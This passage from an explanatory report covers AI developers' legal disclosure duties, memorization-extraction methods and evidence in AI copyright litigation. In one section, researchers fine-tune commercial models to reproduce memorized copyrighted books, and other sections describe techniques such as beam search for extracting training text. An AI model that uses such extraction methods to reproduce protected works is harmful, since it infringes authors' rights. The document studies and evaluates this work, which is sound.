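Advertising law requires companies to substantiate only the claims they make, so it does little about a developer that makes none. Two states have addressed this by requiring developers to publish information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, how they reduce that risk, and how they use outside evaluators. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage,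 in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological weapons attack.

SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. Developers may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but they must describe the kind of information they removed, justify removing it and keep the full version for five years.

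This law covers statements such as Anthropic's judgment that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the CB-2 threshold for biological weapons. If the company had hidden a test that the model passed, it could be liable. If it ran weak tests in good faith and missed the ability, it would probably be liable only if relying on those tests was unreasonable. The law sets no minimum quality for the tests, does not require an outside audit, and gives no agency the power to test the model. It mainly ensures that a company's public statements match what the company believes, which is useful but does not ensure that those beliefs are correct.

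New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. After amendments in early 2026, it closely follows California's text, including the ban on false statements. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days, and raises the maximum penalty for repeat violations to $3 million. It also creates an office inside the state's financial regulator that can write further rules. This office could eventually specify what counts as a credible test, but the act does not require it to rerun any tests.

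### The European Union's power to test

The EU's AI Act lets a regulator look beyond the developer's account. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. These duties began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. This summer's amendment, which postponed the act's rules for high-risk AI systems, did not change these dates.

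Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose and a deadline, and the Commission can fine the developer for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Article 92 lets the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these models, evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may appoint outside experts and demand access to the model through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

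The Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025, translates the act's general duties into procedures. Its safety chapter requires developers to send the AI Office a report on each new model. The report must justify the decision to release the model and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This partly addresses Mowshowitz's complaint that Anthropic had not made clear what score would have crossed its threshold, though the public may see only a summary. The chapter also calls for outside evaluators in most cases, but exempts developers that cannot find qualified ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, and Meta refused. A developer that does not follow the Code must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

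That last rule puts more of the burden on the developer than either state law does. But Articles 91 and 92 grant powers and do not require routine checks, so a model can go on sale in Europe without the AI Office having tested it.

### A technical statement in a prospectus

Securities law covers a company's technical statements as well as its accounts. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that had claimed its voice AI eliminated the need for people to take drive-through orders. In fact, human workers had intervened in most orders.

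The rules are strictest for a registration statement, which a company files before it first sells shares to the public. If the statement contains an important falsehood when it takes effect, investors can sue the company. They must prove that the statement was false or misleading, but not that the company meant to deceive them. The SEC does not check in advance whether the statement is accurate. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

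In this November 10 amendment, Anthropic disclosed that it had met a threshold in its safety policy. The threshold concerns AI doubling the earlier pace of progress in AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the passage in three versions of the filing. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it "may not identify" a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already occurred. On November 10, along with disclosing that it had met the threshold, it removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

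Liability may explain some of these edits. US courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. A company preparing to sell shares therefore has good reason to change "may" to "has". It has less reason to worry about overstating a risk, because investors rarely sue over a warning that proves excessive.

The new statement would be difficult to test. Anthropic based its determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, in the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both judgments can be true, because one covers a single model and the other covers the expected direction of the company's research. But in the filing,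 Anthropic does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw some of the unpublished evidence, but Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from sharing the forecasts.

In *Omnicare* (2015), a pharmacy company had told investors it believed its contracts were legal. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion that turns out wrong is generally not a false statement, but it can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion that a reasonable investor would want, such as that it never asked a lawyer. An investor who challenged Anthropic's determination would therefore have to attack the basis for the forecast, and would probably need internal documents to do so. Congress has protected many forward-looking statements by listed companies from private lawsuits, but that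 protection does not cover statements made in a company's initial public offering.

### How courts review an agency's science

A developer that disagrees with a regulator's technical finding can challenge it in court, but the review is narrower than a trial. For a US federal agency's finding, the court usually asks whether substantial evidence supports it and whether the agency reasonably explained its decision. Substantial evidence means enough for a reasonable mind to accept the conclusion, which is a lower standard than "more likely than not".

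*Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019) shows how much this differs from *Daubert*. A man seeking disability benefits asked a government expert for the private surveys behind her testimony about the number of jobs he could still do. She refused, to protect her clients' confidentiality. The Supreme Court held that the agency could rely on her testimony anyway, although a refusal like hers might count against an expert in some cases. By this reasoning, an agency might rely on a developer's confidential test results when it clears a model, and an outside group that challenged the decision could lose without seeing the results.

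The Supreme Court held in a 1983 case about nuclear waste that judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions at the edge of scientific knowledge. The same year, the Court threw out an agency's decision to drop a car-safety requirement because the agency had not seriously considered an obvious alternative, requiring airbags. An agency that restricted a model because it might help people make weapons would get considerable leeway on that prediction, but could lose if it ignored the developer's contrary tests. It would get no special deference on what its statute means, which federal judges have decided for themselves since *Loper Bright* (2024).

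EU courts give the Commission some discretion on complex technical questions, but they check whether its evidence is accurate, reliable and complete enough to support its conclusion. They can also cancel or change a fine the Commission imposes under the AI Act themselves.

### Who has to prove what, and how soon

The regimes divide the work of proof differently.

| Regime | What the developer must do | Who must prove what in a dispute |
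|---|---|---|
| FTC advertising law | Hold adequate evidence before making a claim | The company identifies its evidence; the FTC proves it inadequate |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Publish its framework and risk summaries, without material falsehoods | The state proves that a statement was false or misleading |
| EU AI Act | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, and provide documents and access on demand | A developer outside the Code shows that its methods are adequate; the Commission proves a violation before fining |
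| US securities law | Tell investors nothing false or misleading that matters to them | Investors prove that the statement was false or misleading |

None of them requires a developer to prove to a regulator that a model is safe before releasing it, as a drug company must for a new medicine. The argument for such a rule is that the developer has the evidence and creates the risk, and that some harms cannot be undone. Courts have accepted precaution on similar grounds. In 1976 a federal appeals court upheld limits on lead in gasoline although nobody could show that lead from exhaust alone had already harmed the public. A month's delay that costs a developer and its customers $50 million would break even if the extra testing prevented a 5% chance of a $1 billion disaster.

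But nobody knows that 5% figure, and a regulator that demands proof before good tests exist may end up giving official approval to bad ones. It may also keep useful products off the market and favor companies that can afford the paperwork. In 1980 the US Supreme Court struck down a strict workplace limit on benzene, a chemical that causes leukemia, because the agency had not first found that the existing level posed a significant risk. The lead opinion did not require certainty, and it allowed cautious assumptions that reputable scientists support. The EU's courts took a similar position in 2002, when they upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed. They held that regulators need not wait for full proof of harm but cannot act on a purely hypothetical risk.

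The FTC asks for more evidence when a false claim would do more harm, which is a reasonable model for AI. A claim that a model cannot help someone build a biological weapon needs far more support than a claim that a chatbot writes better emails. A regulator with the necessary powers could restrict risky uses until the developer provides that support. To keep the restriction from lasting longer than it is needed, the regulator should specify in advance which test results would lift it and set a date for reviewing them.

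## How to show that a model has memorized a text

To decide whether a model has memorized a text, a judge must rely on indirect evidence, namely the probabilities the model assigns to the text's words. Experts disagree mostly about how high those probabilities must be before the model's general command of English can no longer explain them, and about which other text to compare them with.

### The probability of a passage

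The probability that a model will write a particular passage after a given prompt is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn, assuming that it has already written the tokens before:

P(passage | prompt) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × … × pₙ

Researchers call the chance that a model will write a given passage in one attempt the generation probability. It shrinks quickly as passages get longer. A model that assigns 99% probability to each token of a 50-token passage will write the passage in about 60% of attempts. At 90% per token, it will write it about once in 194 attempts, and at 50%, about once in a quadrillion.

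An expert who has the weights can feed the passage to the model and read the probability it assigns to each token. This lets them measure how likely the model is to produce the passage, even when that probability is far too small to observe by sampling. An expert who has only a public chatbot usually has to send the same prompt many times and count how many responses reproduce the passage.

### Three methods of extraction

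In the most common method, discoverable extraction, the expert gives the model 50 tokens from a training text and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50, or about 37 words. As Cooper (2026) explains in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, researchers treat a 50-token match as the minimum for a credible claim, because shorter matches are too often coincidences. The test uses greedy decoding, which means the software always picks the most likely next token. This gives a yes or no for each passage, and another expert who repeats the test with the same settings and hardware will get the same answer.

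Probabilistic extraction measures the generation probability under random sampling, which is closer to how consumer products work. This method and greedy decoding can give different results for the same weights. Suppose a model assigns 99% probability to each of 49 of a passage's 50 tokens, but at the remaining position assigns 40% to the right token and 50% to a wrong one. Greedy decoding picks the wrong token and fails to reproduce the passage, although random sampling would produce it in about a quarter of attempts. In the earlier example with 90% per token, greedy decoding produces the passage every time, while random sampling produces it about once in 194 attempts.

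Near-verbatim extraction also counts passages with small departures from the original, such as up to five changed tokens. This matters in court because a copy does not have to be exact to infringe copyright. In an extreme case from *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) gave Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 70B a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and it generated nearly the whole 304-page book. The output matched their reference copy by 99.2%. Most of the differences were in formatting or American spelling, since the reference copy was British. A strict verbatim test would have counted many passages with these differences as failures.

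The researchers used beam search for this experiment, in which the software follows several promising continuations at once and keeps the most likely. The same procedure extracted hundreds of pages of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from the model, starting from the novel's first sentence. But it extracted none of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which Meta had also used in training. The model instead wrote new prose about the book's characters. An expert therefore cannot infer from one memorized book that the same model has memorized another.

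### Why reproducing a text is not proof

In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) ran a deliberately flawed test of memorization. They gave Wikipedia passages to OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a model whose training data is public, and asked it to repeat them word for word. It repeated 70.1% of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 passages from entries that postdated its training. An expert who had run only the first half could truthfully testify that the model reproduced 70% of the training passages in the test, but this would not be evidence of memorization, because the model did just as well on passages it had not been trained on.

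The same mistake can occur in published research. One method searches for a string of tokens that makes a model produce a chosen sentence, and counts the sentence as memorized if the string is shorter than the sentence. Using a slightly relaxed test of success, Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token string that made Llama 2 13B produce a famous 17-token remark by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found a 22-token string for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model's training ended. That string contained several of Brunson's own words. The model may well have memorized Gretzky's remark, but this method can't establish that it did.

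### The matched comparison

Cooper and colleagues propose to run the same test on training text and on comparable text the model never saw. The unseen passages, called controls, should resemble the passage in dispute in source, format and length. The expert fixes the model, the prompts, the decoding method and the acceptable false-positive rate before seeing any scores. The score is usually the generation probability. The expert then calculates:

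p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the disputed passage) / (N + 1)

If N, the number of controls, is 999 and 4 of them score at least as high as the disputed passage, the p-value is (1 + 4) / (1 + 999), or 0.005. An expert who chose a false-positive rate of 1% in advance can claim memorization, because 0.005 is below 0.01, but an expert who chose 0.1% cannot.

The formula works because an unseen passage that resembles the controls is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 5 in 1,000 chance of landing in the top five. With N controls, p cannot fall below 1/(N + 1), even if no control scores as high as the disputed passage. Certifying a 1% false-positive rate therefore takes at least 99 controls, and an expert who tested only 50 unseen articles can't certify a rate below about 2%.

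This supplies the known error rate that courts consider under *Daubert*, with two qualifications. First, the certified rate is an average over all the sets of controls the expert might have drawn. With 5,000 controls and a certified rate of 0.1%, the true rate exceeds 0.1% for 44% of possible sets, but stays below 0.18% for 95% of them. Second, the rate applies to each passage separately, so false alarms add up in a large search. To keep the chance of one or more false claims below 5% across 5,000 passages, an expert using the simplest correction would need 99,999 controls. Limiting the share of claims that are false takes far fewer controls.

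Opposing experts will probably argue most about whether the controls match. Wikipedia entries from 2024 describe events that are absent from training data collected through 2023, so a model trained on that data may predict these entries less accurately than older ones it has not memorized. That would set the threshold for memorization too low and overstate how much the model has memorized. Controls that quote older text have the opposite effect, because the model may have memorized the quotation. Cooper and colleagues found old text in 12 of their 5,000 Wikipedia controls. Removing those 12 raised the measured memorization rate at their strictest setting from 0.44% to 3.06%. A developer's expert who fails to screen out a dozen such controls could therefore hide most of a model's memorization.

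### Results for Wikipedia and for books

The Wikipedia experiment tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 passages from entries in its training data and 5,000 from later entries. The researchers gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and used greedy decoding to see whether it would continue the passage correctly.

| Length of the continuation | Training passages reproduced | False-positive rate from unseen passages |
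|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

At 10 tokens, the model's extraction rate on text it never saw is about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate. At 50 tokens, all the false positives come from a single control, which turned out to contain older text.

With probabilistic extraction and a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, a 10-token continuation counted as memorized only if the model's probability of generating it was above 95%. For a 50-token continuation, the threshold was about 1 in 112,000. After subtracting false positives, the estimated share of continuations memorized was 1.06% for the short ones and 2.64% for the long ones. An expert who wants many matches will prefer short passages, but long ones provide better evidence of memorization.

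Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on books in its training data and compared each with a later book by the same author. They scored every overlapping 50-token passage, using the 50 tokens before it as the prompt. They then removed quotations from older works from the later book, such as the lines from Poe's "The Raven" in *Sunrise on the Reaping*, and used the highest remaining score as the threshold for memorization.

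| Book in the training data | Later book used as the control | Share memorized | Share above a threshold 100,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 31.3% | 28.4% |

Only one passage in a fourth book, Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*, cleared the threshold, so the method does not find memorization everywhere it is applied.

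The thresholds are very low because they apply to the combined probability of 50 tokens. For *The Da Vinci Code*, the threshold was 10⁻²¹, or one in a billion trillion, which is an average of about 38% per token. No 50-token passage of Dan Brown's later novel scored higher after the quotations were removed. These book results have no certified false-positive rate, because overlapping passages from a single control book are not independent draws from a larger group. The threshold is only the highest score the researchers observed, and a developer's expert could fairly ask whether a different novel would have produced a higher one.

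Much of what the model has memorized cannot practically be extracted. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* lies in passages that someone could expect to extract verbatim within 100,000 attempts each, or 18.7% if small changes are allowed. A passage at the threshold would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand per second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore want to reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that both meets the threshold and appears within a realistic number of attempts. Even the 12.3% overstates what a reader without the book could get, because each prompt contains the book's preceding words. But the figure is based on random sampling, and someone who can run beam search on the weights may recover passages that sampling would almost never produce.

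### What a failed test leaves open

If a passage does not clear the threshold, the expert cannot say whether the model memorized it. The matched comparison limits false positives but not false negatives. The model may have memorized the passage but reproduce it only with a different prompt or decoding method. Researchers have repeatedly found more memorization as their methods improved. Probabilistic extraction revealed text that greedy decoding had missed, and near-verbatim extraction revealed more. For *Sandman Slim*, Lemley and Cooper say only that the model "apparently" did not retain enough to reproduce the book.

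A developer's expert who reports finding no memorization has shown only that one procedure did not detect it. The expert could test the procedure on a text that the model has almost certainly memorized, such as the Gettysburg Address. If the procedure can't recover that speech, its failure to recover a newspaper article is uninformative. If it can, the negative result is more persuasive, though the model may still have memorized the article too weakly for the procedure to detect.

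### Text the model was not trained on

Some researchers doubt that extraction is reliable evidence at all. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, point out that a model can complete a sum it has never seen because it has learned to add. They also ran what was in effect a matched comparison, using small models trained on text without duplicates. When the training set was large enough, the models reproduced unseen passages about as often as training passages, so the comparison found no memorization.

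In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Ken Liu and colleagues identified passages that a model could complete, removed them from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete some of them, often because near-copies or fragments had survived the removal. The researchers also built training sets that made a model complete a chosen text that appeared nowhere in them. A developer could cite this work to argue that a model's ability to finish an article does not prove that the article was in its training data.

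Cooper and colleagues reply that both studies treated near-copies of training text as unseen text. If a model was trained on a slightly altered version of an article, they count its ability to complete the original as memorization. They add that a negative result from one procedure is not evidence of what another would find. Their point about near-copies answers most of the natural examples, because for copyright purposes a near-copy of an article is still largely the article. It does not show where the model got the text. A model could have learned a newspaper's paragraph from the newspaper's website, a licensed reprint or a blog that quoted it, and the matched comparison cannot distinguish these. A plaintiff who needs to prove that the developer copied from a particular source will also need the training data or records of how the developer collected it.

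The results from specially built training sets are harder to attribute to near-copies. They show that a model can, in principle, assemble a text from pieces. But someone has to design such a set with the target text in mind, so assembly from pieces is an unlikely explanation when a model produces hundreds of pages of *Harry Potter*.

*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) accepts that people can reconstruct training text from a model but denies that this necessarily shows the model contains a copy. It compares extraction to reconstructing an image from a brain scan, where the recognizable picture appears only after a separate step of interpretation. Lemley and Cooper answer that extraction has no such step, since the model being tested writes the text itself. Their answer is convincing when a one-sentence prompt yields most of a novel, but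 weaker when the prompt contains much of the text the model is supposed to have memorized.

### The dispute over fine-tuned models

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning made commercial models reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples, and some developers sell it as a service. Would-be plaintiffs have already considered citing the paper in copyright suits. How much a prompt can reveal to the model is central to a dispute about the paper.

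The researchers split books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarize each one. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand the summaries into the original excerpts. They tested the models on summaries from 81 other books, collecting 100 attempts at each excerpt. They counted a word in a book as covered if it was part of a run of at least five words that also appeared in any attempt. Because summaries often repeat phrases from a book, they first removed five-word runs already in the prompt.

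Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced an average of 7.36% of each book and never more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning, the longest verbatim passage from any of the models exceeded 460 words. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text by more than 30 other authors, whereas fine-tuning on machine-written stories had much less effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning caused the models to reproduce text they had memorized in their original training. They found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta publishes both with and without chat training. The version without chat training reproduced a lot of book text, while the chat version reproduced very little until the researchers fine-tuned it on Murakami's novels.

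Cooper, who also led the work on matched comparisons, agrees that fine-tuning can reveal memorization and that the longest matches are genuine, but objects to the coverage figure. A five-word match is far shorter than the usual 37 words, and any competent writer could produce a phrase like "two cups on the table". The summaries also supply details that a model can use to produce matches. If a summary mentions Frodo, Sam and a walk down to the marsh, a model can write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" even if it was never trained on the book. The filter would not remove this match, because the summary arranges the same details differently.

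Cooper's main complaint is that Liu and colleagues did not run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training. When they fine-tuned models on machine-written stories instead, they still tested a book that the models had probably been trained on. GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* in that experiment was 19.4%. According to Cooper, they treated this as near-zero extraction, although the same figure in the main experiment would have meant that the model had memorized almost a fifth of the book.

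Cooper also complained that the paper did not say how long the matches were. The current version does, and the breakdown supports much of the criticism. When the researchers fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, average coverage was 48.54%. But 76.6% of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in matches of 50 words or more. Multiplying average coverage by that 5.6% suggests that these long matches covered about 3% of a typical book. Including every match of at least 20 words would raise this to about 6%, so the share that meets the 37-word convention is between the two.

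Some books are exceptions. In GPT-4o's output, matches of 50 words or more covered 68.9% of *Coraline* and 43.6% of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. A hint in a summary can't plausibly account for that much exact wording. Neil Gaiman, *Coraline*'s author, would have strong evidence that GPT-4o memorized his book. For a typical book in the study, the evidence would cover only a few scattered passages.

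Liu and colleagues also mention two controls for chance, which compare the test books with unrelated books and with the text the models wrote for those unrelated books. As described, these controls account for coincidence but not for the help a model gets from a summary of the passage it is prompted to write. The same problem affects their finding that the three models tended to reproduce the same parts of the same books. They attribute this to shared training data, but the models also worked from summaries of the same excerpts.

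Even a large coverage figure would not show that readers could use the model instead of buying the book. Someone needs the book to write the summaries, find the matching fragments among 100 attempts and put them in order. Cooper estimates that generating the text cost about $11,500 for GPT-4o alone. These obstacles weaken the claim that fine-tuned models could replace the books in the market, but not the evidence that the weights encode parts of them.

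### When a probability counts as a copy

US copyright law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is "fixed", meaning the object is stable enough for someone to perceive or reproduce the work from it. No American court has decided whether a model's weights can meet this definition for a text the model has memorized. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to ask how easily someone can get the work out of the model. Lemley, a Stanford law professor, has represented defendants in some of the cases they discuss, including suits against Meta and Anthropic, but had no clients as of July 2026.

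On one reading, Llama 3.1 70B probably contains a copy of the first *Harry Potter* book, because a short prompt reliably produces nearly all of it. As far as current methods can detect, the model contains no copy of *Sandman Slim*. The difficult cases are works that a model reproduces only once in hundreds or thousands of attempts.

Suppose a model produces a page of a novel once in 1,000 attempts and writes something different each of the other 999 times. Nobody would say the model already stored those 999 texts. It generated them on request, much as a word processor can produce any book without containing it. Lemley and Cooper think the page from the novel may deserve the same treatment. They also give the best argument against this view. The page might have a probability of 1 in 1,000 while each of the other texts had a probability of 1 in 100 million, which would make the page 100,000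 times more likely than any of the alternatives. They tentatively conclude that such a model holds the ingredients of a copy but not a copy.

This legal standard is much stricter than the scientific one. In *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann wrote that the probability of producing a near-exact copy must be "high enough to rule out coincidence". For a long passage, a probability of 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in a billion easily satisfies that. Lemley and Cooper accept this as a test of memorization but not as proof of a copy in the legal sense. A judge could therefore accept that Llama 3.1 70B has memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and still find that the model contains a copy of much less.

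A weakness of their approach, which they partly acknowledge, is that ease of extraction depends on the software. A passage with a probability of 1 in 1,000 may still be more likely than any other continuation, so beam search may find it on every run, although random sampling would take about 1,000 attempts. Whether the same weights contain a copy would then depend on which expert's method the judge preferred, and a better method invented later could change the answer for an unchanged model.

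If the weights contain a copy, making the model infringes copyright unless a defense applies, even if nobody prompts it for the text. Copying part of a work can be enough. Every download of an open-weight model would make another copy, and a court could order the model destroyed. Lemley and Cooper suggest two defenses. A court might treat a copy that users can hardly ever extract as too trivial to count, although no court has yet applied that doctrine to a model. It might also find fair use, for much the same reasons courts have accepted for training, especially if the memorized text never reaches anyone.

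Because memorization varies so much between books and between models, Lemley and Cooper treat whether a model contains a copy as a question of evidence for each work in each model. A large group of authors would therefore find it hard to prove their case with a single experiment, since a result for *Harry Potter* in one version of Llama is weak evidence about another novel or the next version.

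## How memorization has been proved and disputed in court

The copyright litigation against OpenAI in New York has produced an unusually large body of evidence on memorization. Experts have searched 108 million ChatGPT conversations for copied text and sent OpenAI's models more than 250 million prompts. According to OpenAI, both sides' experts found very few copies in the conversations. The parties disagree about whether those conversations were a fair sample and what a low count proves.

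### What the experts measured

OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed to request judgment in the news cases, summarizes tests by OpenAI's expert and by the publishers' experts. Every result in this table comes from OpenAI's account of these tests.

| Test | Who ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search of 20 million ChatGPT conversations | OpenAI's expert | 24 verbatim copies |
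| Searches of ChatGPT conversations | Publishers' experts | Copies in 0.000002% to 0.00011% of conversations, depending on the publisher |
| Prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles | OpenAI's expert | No copies in over 68,000 outputs |
| More than 9,400 adversarial prompts aimed at 19 articles | OpenAI's expert | 2.3% of the articles' content, on average |
| More than 250 million prompts designed to force copying | Experts for The New York Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis | Partial copies of under 2.6% of those publishers' articles, averaging under 4.4% of each |

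The 24 copies in 20 million conversations amount to 1.2 per million. If the sample was random and copies occur independently of each other, a count of 24 has a 95% confidence interval of about 15 to 36. At the measured rate, 10 billion conversations would contain about 12,000 copies, with an interval of roughly 7,700 to 18,000. That number of conversations is realistic, since the publishers say that OpenAI has tens of billions of ChatGPT logs in compressed storage. The parties could therefore cite the same rate to argue that copies are "extremely rare" or that there are "thousands of copies".

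The publishers' rates are hard to compare. The Intercept's rate of 0.000002% would be less than half a conversation in 20 million, so it must come from a larger set of conversations. A publisher with fewer articles will also tend to have a lower rate, however well the model has memorized each one.

OpenAI says the longest verbatim passages in the logs are 29 and 43 words. Matches shorter than the usual 37 words may be coincidences or common quotations. The company also says that the parties' opening expert reports identified 68 alleged copies across the 108 million conversations, and that the source of 63 would have been obvious to the user.

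The finding of no copies in 68,000 outputs is weaker than it sounds because the outputs concerned only 710 articles, about 96 per article, and repeated questions about one article reveal little about the others. When a random sample of n items contains no examples of something, its true frequency could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 710 articles, that upper limit is about 0.42%. The publishers are suing over 10.8 million works, so prompts like these might still extract text from as many as 45,000 of them.

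The adversarial test covered one article from each of 19 news outlets. An average of 2.3% could mean that the model reproduced a little of every article, or 44% of one and none of the other 18. The average also gives The New York Times, which is suing over about 6 million articles, the same weight as a small local paper.

Even if the publishers' 250 million prompts were unrealistic, 2.6% of the articles is a large number, and would be more than 150,000 for The New York Times' share alone. The percentage also depends on whether the experts tried every article, because any they skipped would count as not copied.

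In its parallel brief against the book authors, OpenAI (2026) reports that its expert found 14 verbatim or nearly verbatim passages in the same 20 million conversations. All but two were 32 words or shorter, and the longest was 122 words. The authors' side found 31 such passages in the larger set of 108 million conversations. Their expert also sent the models more than 5.3 million prompts, most of which supplied a passage from a book and asked for the next part. The longest continuous match was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*.

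OpenAI stresses that this was only 0.62% of the novel. Percentages like this favor writers of short works, though, and courts do not treat them as decisive. In 1985 the US Supreme Court ruled against a magazine that had quoted about 300 words from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir, partly because the words came from the most important part of the book. In its defense, OpenAI cites the *Google Books* case, in which the court found fair use even though researchers for the authors had managed to see 16% of a book through Google's search tool.

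### What users see and what the model contains

A search of chat logs estimates the share of conversations in which users see copied text. A test of memorization should instead estimate the share of tested articles or passages that the model has memorized. A model could have memorized a million articles and still show almost no copying in its logs if users rarely asked for them.

According to OpenAI, over 95% of the New York Times articles in the case appeared before November 2015, and two-thirds before 1981. OpenAI reasonably argues that copying articles this old could not hurt the market for current news. But few people ask a chatbot for a news report from 1970, so the chat logs contain very few conversations that could show whether the model had memorized these articles.

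Even for user behavior, all conversations may be the wrong denominator. While resisting an order to hand over the logs, OpenAI (2025) told the court the publishers had conceded that more than 99.99% of the 20 million conversations were unrelated to their claims about copied output. That leaves fewer than 2,000, and 24 copies among 2,000 conversations would be 1.2%. This figure is probably too high, because a conversation may have counted as relevant because it contained copied text. To learn how ChatGPT responds to people who want an article, an expert should count the conversations in which users asked for one.

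Proving that a particular article was in the training data takes different evidence. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that The New York Times and the Daily News group seek judgment only on articles that closely match a text in the developers' files. At least 80% of an article's three-word sequences must appear in that text, and the two must share a run of 16 words. According to OpenAI, the publishers' experts say the company trained on only 6.3 million of the 10.8 million works. If that proportion holds for the three publishers that ran the large test, 2.6% of all their articles would be about 4.5% of their articles in the training data. A memorization rate should exclude texts the model never saw, except as controls.

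The book authors take a broader view of what a model contains. In their motion, they argue that OpenAI encoded their "word choice, syntax, turns of phrase, characters" and other protected elements in its models (Class Plaintiffs, 2026). Searches for verbatim text would miss most of this. But copyright does not protect ordinary syntax or an author's general style, so the plaintiffs would still have to separate what it does protect from what any reader could learn from their books.

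The New York Times' best-known evidence is an exhibit to its original complaint, with 100 examples of GPT-4 continuing the newspaper's articles almost word for word. The exhibit does not give the number of attempts behind those examples. OpenAI responded that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands. In March 2026, OpenAI asked for the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit and for permission to question the consultant who had worked on it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). The number of attempts matters for showing how often ChatGPT copies, but much less for showing that GPT-4 had memorized those articles, because a long verbatim passage is very unlikely to appear by chance even in tens of thousands of tries.

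The rate also doesn't matter much for a claim that a specific answer infringed copyright. One proven example is enough, and the rate affects only how many such claims there are.

### The order to produce 20 million conversations

OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, a statement on its website, that The New York Times demanded 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025. The publishers later requested a sample of 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step. At the same rate of copying, a sample of 120 million would have narrowed the confidence interval from 15–36 copies per 20 million conversations to about 20–28. It would not have corrected any bias in which conversations OpenAI had kept.

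OpenAI then refused to hand over the whole sample, citing privacy. On November 7, 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence in the case, ordered it to produce the full sample. Her order (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) cited a California case in which a judge had made Anthropic produce its entire sample of five million records. The publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2025) called OpenAI's privacy concern "a pretext". OpenAI (2025) argued in a further appeal that the scale of the disclosure was out of proportion to the needs of the case.

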